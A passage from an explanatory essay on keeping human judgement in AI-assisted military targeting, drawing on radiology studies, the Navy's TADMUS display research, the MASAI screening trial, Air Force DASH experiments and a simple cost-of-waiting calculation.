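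Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from five radiologists, five conditions visible on chest X-rays and one image classifier. When both kinds of error counted equally, the more information a radiologist added in a case, the more that information tended to be worth (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease, the relation disappeared. In the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, about 97 per cent of the judgements had no estimated effect on the decision. The "truth" for each radiologist was the majority vote of the other four, so an error they all shared would go undetected.

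This is a sound objection to reviews that can't change anything, but the result depends on which actions are available. If staff can also look again, the analyst's doubt is useful over a wider range. In the first row, suppose a second look always reveals the truth and is half as bad as missing a sound target. At 90 per cent, striking at once is still slightly better. At 85 per cent, the second look is better, so her doubt now changes the decision.

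### Displays that keep the evidence in view

An approver can form her own doubts only if she sees the evidence. After the Stark and Vincennes incidents, the US Navy worked on this problem in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which produced a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

Hutchins and colleagues describe six modules. One draws each aircraft's recent course, speed and height, so officers can see a climb without remembering the last reading. Another compares the aircraft with typical values for threats and non-threats and marks each reading as a fit, a misfit or unknown. A third shows which actions, such as a warning, the crew can still take and when it will be too late to take them. The other three give current readings, rank the tracks and issue alerts, and explain the assessment.

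The explanatory module, called "basis for assessment", is the most relevant to tacit cues. For each possible conclusion, it lists the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer has to accept to believe it. For Flight 655, the entry for "threat" would presumably have listed the climb and the civil air corridor as evidence against, and the assumption that an F-14 was flying with its radar off. The display also marks missing data. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which showing Army intelligence analysts the uncertainty in enemy positions reduced their confirmation bias.

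The designers changed their minds about filtering. Hutchins and Kowalski first planned to reduce clutter by showing only tracks that might be of interest. Officers who tried early versions said they wanted the raw data when deciding whether to fire, and in the later prototype they could call it up for any track. The designers also mostly avoided displays that give an order without the reasons, because an officer has to work backwards from such an order to check it.

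Hutchins and colleagues report that the prototype significantly improved experienced officers' decisions in tests, but they don't say by how much. The tests took place in a simulator, and the officers had far more context than an approver looking at a yellow box.

The prototype also had a limit that better graphics can't remove. It compared eight readings with preset ranges and sorted the evidence under conclusions its designers had chosen in advance. Michael Riley's cue on HMS Gloucester may have been the distance from the coast at which a track first appeared. That distance could hardly have been among the eight readings, because nobody had identified it as a cue when he used it. Access to the raw radar picture would at least have let him see it.

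### Sending uncertain cases to a person

People can't study the raw evidence for every target, so they need a rule for choosing which targets to examine. Breast cancer screening offers the best evidence that this can work. Sweden's MASAI trial enrolled more than 105,000 women and split them into two groups. In one, software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In results published in 2025, screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings and no significant rise in false positives.

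The researchers then followed both groups to see what had been missed. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with the software (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). Few targeting systems could produce a comparable figure, because that requires following up everyone who got a clean result.

It may be better to assign each case to either a person or a program than to have them share it. In a 2023 experiment with professional radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that showing them an AI's prediction didn't reliably improve their diagnoses, whereas giving them more context about the patient did. They gave the prediction too little weight and didn't account for its overlap with what they had already seen.

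The obvious rule for targeting is to send a person the cases closest to the threshold for striking. Shah and colleagues improved on this rule by also predicting what the reviewer was likely to say, but only where the reviewer's judgement could often change the decision. Both rules rely on the program's probabilities. In one of the team's simulations, an error that would turn a probability of 90 per cent into about 77 or 96 per cent caused the method to wrongly estimate that human review had value in about half the cases where it had none.

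The workshop shows how dangerous this is. A program that counted one driver's truck, phone and crates as three separate clues put the probability that the workshop was a weapons store at 89 per cent. If the threshold were 80 per cent, the rule might send the analyst other targets before the workshop. It should therefore also send her targets that have old data, conflicting sources or unfamiliar images, plus a few chosen at random. Only the random ones can reveal mistakes that the other criteria miss, and they would also supply cases for the audit.

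### DASH

The US Air Force has tested a different division of work in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. People and software received the same battle problems and proposed responses, including which aircraft and weapons to use.

In the early results, software was faster than people, but people produced better plans. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in September 2025 that software had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were workable, however. Its mistakes were apparently subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather, and a hurried officer could easily miss them.

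Software did much better in the third experiment, later that year. The Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes on average. These figures compare the best software with people in general, so they probably overstate the gap between a typical system and a good planner. Even so, they give little support for having people write the first draft.

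But both sides were planning responses to a problem somebody had already defined. Even a flawless strike plan would not correct the mistake of treating the workshop as a target. The best argument for DASH-style software is that it could free people to ask what the building is.

### The cost of waiting

Whether to use that time depends on what waiting costs. Let p be the chance that a target is sound, and L the harm of a wrong strike, measured against the value of a correct one. Let q be the chance of losing a sound target during the delay, and c any other cost of checking. If the check settles the question, waiting is better when

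(1 − p) × L > p × q + c.

If L is 10, the left side is 2 for a target the better reviewer flags, because only one in five of her flags is right. The target still has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, so the right side can't exceed 0.8 plus the cost of checking. Staff should therefore check it even if they are certain to lose it by waiting, unless the cost of checking is extraordinarily high. A target she passes is more than 99 per cent likely to be sound, so the left side falls to about 0.09, and waiting is worthwhile only if the target is very unlikely to get away.

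On a warship the values are different. If losing the ship would kill about as many people as shooting down an airliner, L is roughly 1. A captain who is 70 per cent sure that a track is a missile should then wait only while the risk of losing the ship through the delay is below about 43 per cent. The risk may be below that level when the track first appears but above it half a minute later. A doubt is therefore most useful in the first few seconds, when the crew still has time to check it, for example by pointing a height-finding radar at the track.

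Automation has greatly reduced the staff time needed to plan strikes. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports Sankar's claim that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per strike would have fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar is Palantir's chief technology officer and has a commercial interest in the claim, and planning a strike involves much more than identifying the target. But if the claim is even roughly right, spending two hours on each of the better reviewer's 61 flags would use about 3 per cent of the time saved. Staff would also need drones available to look again.
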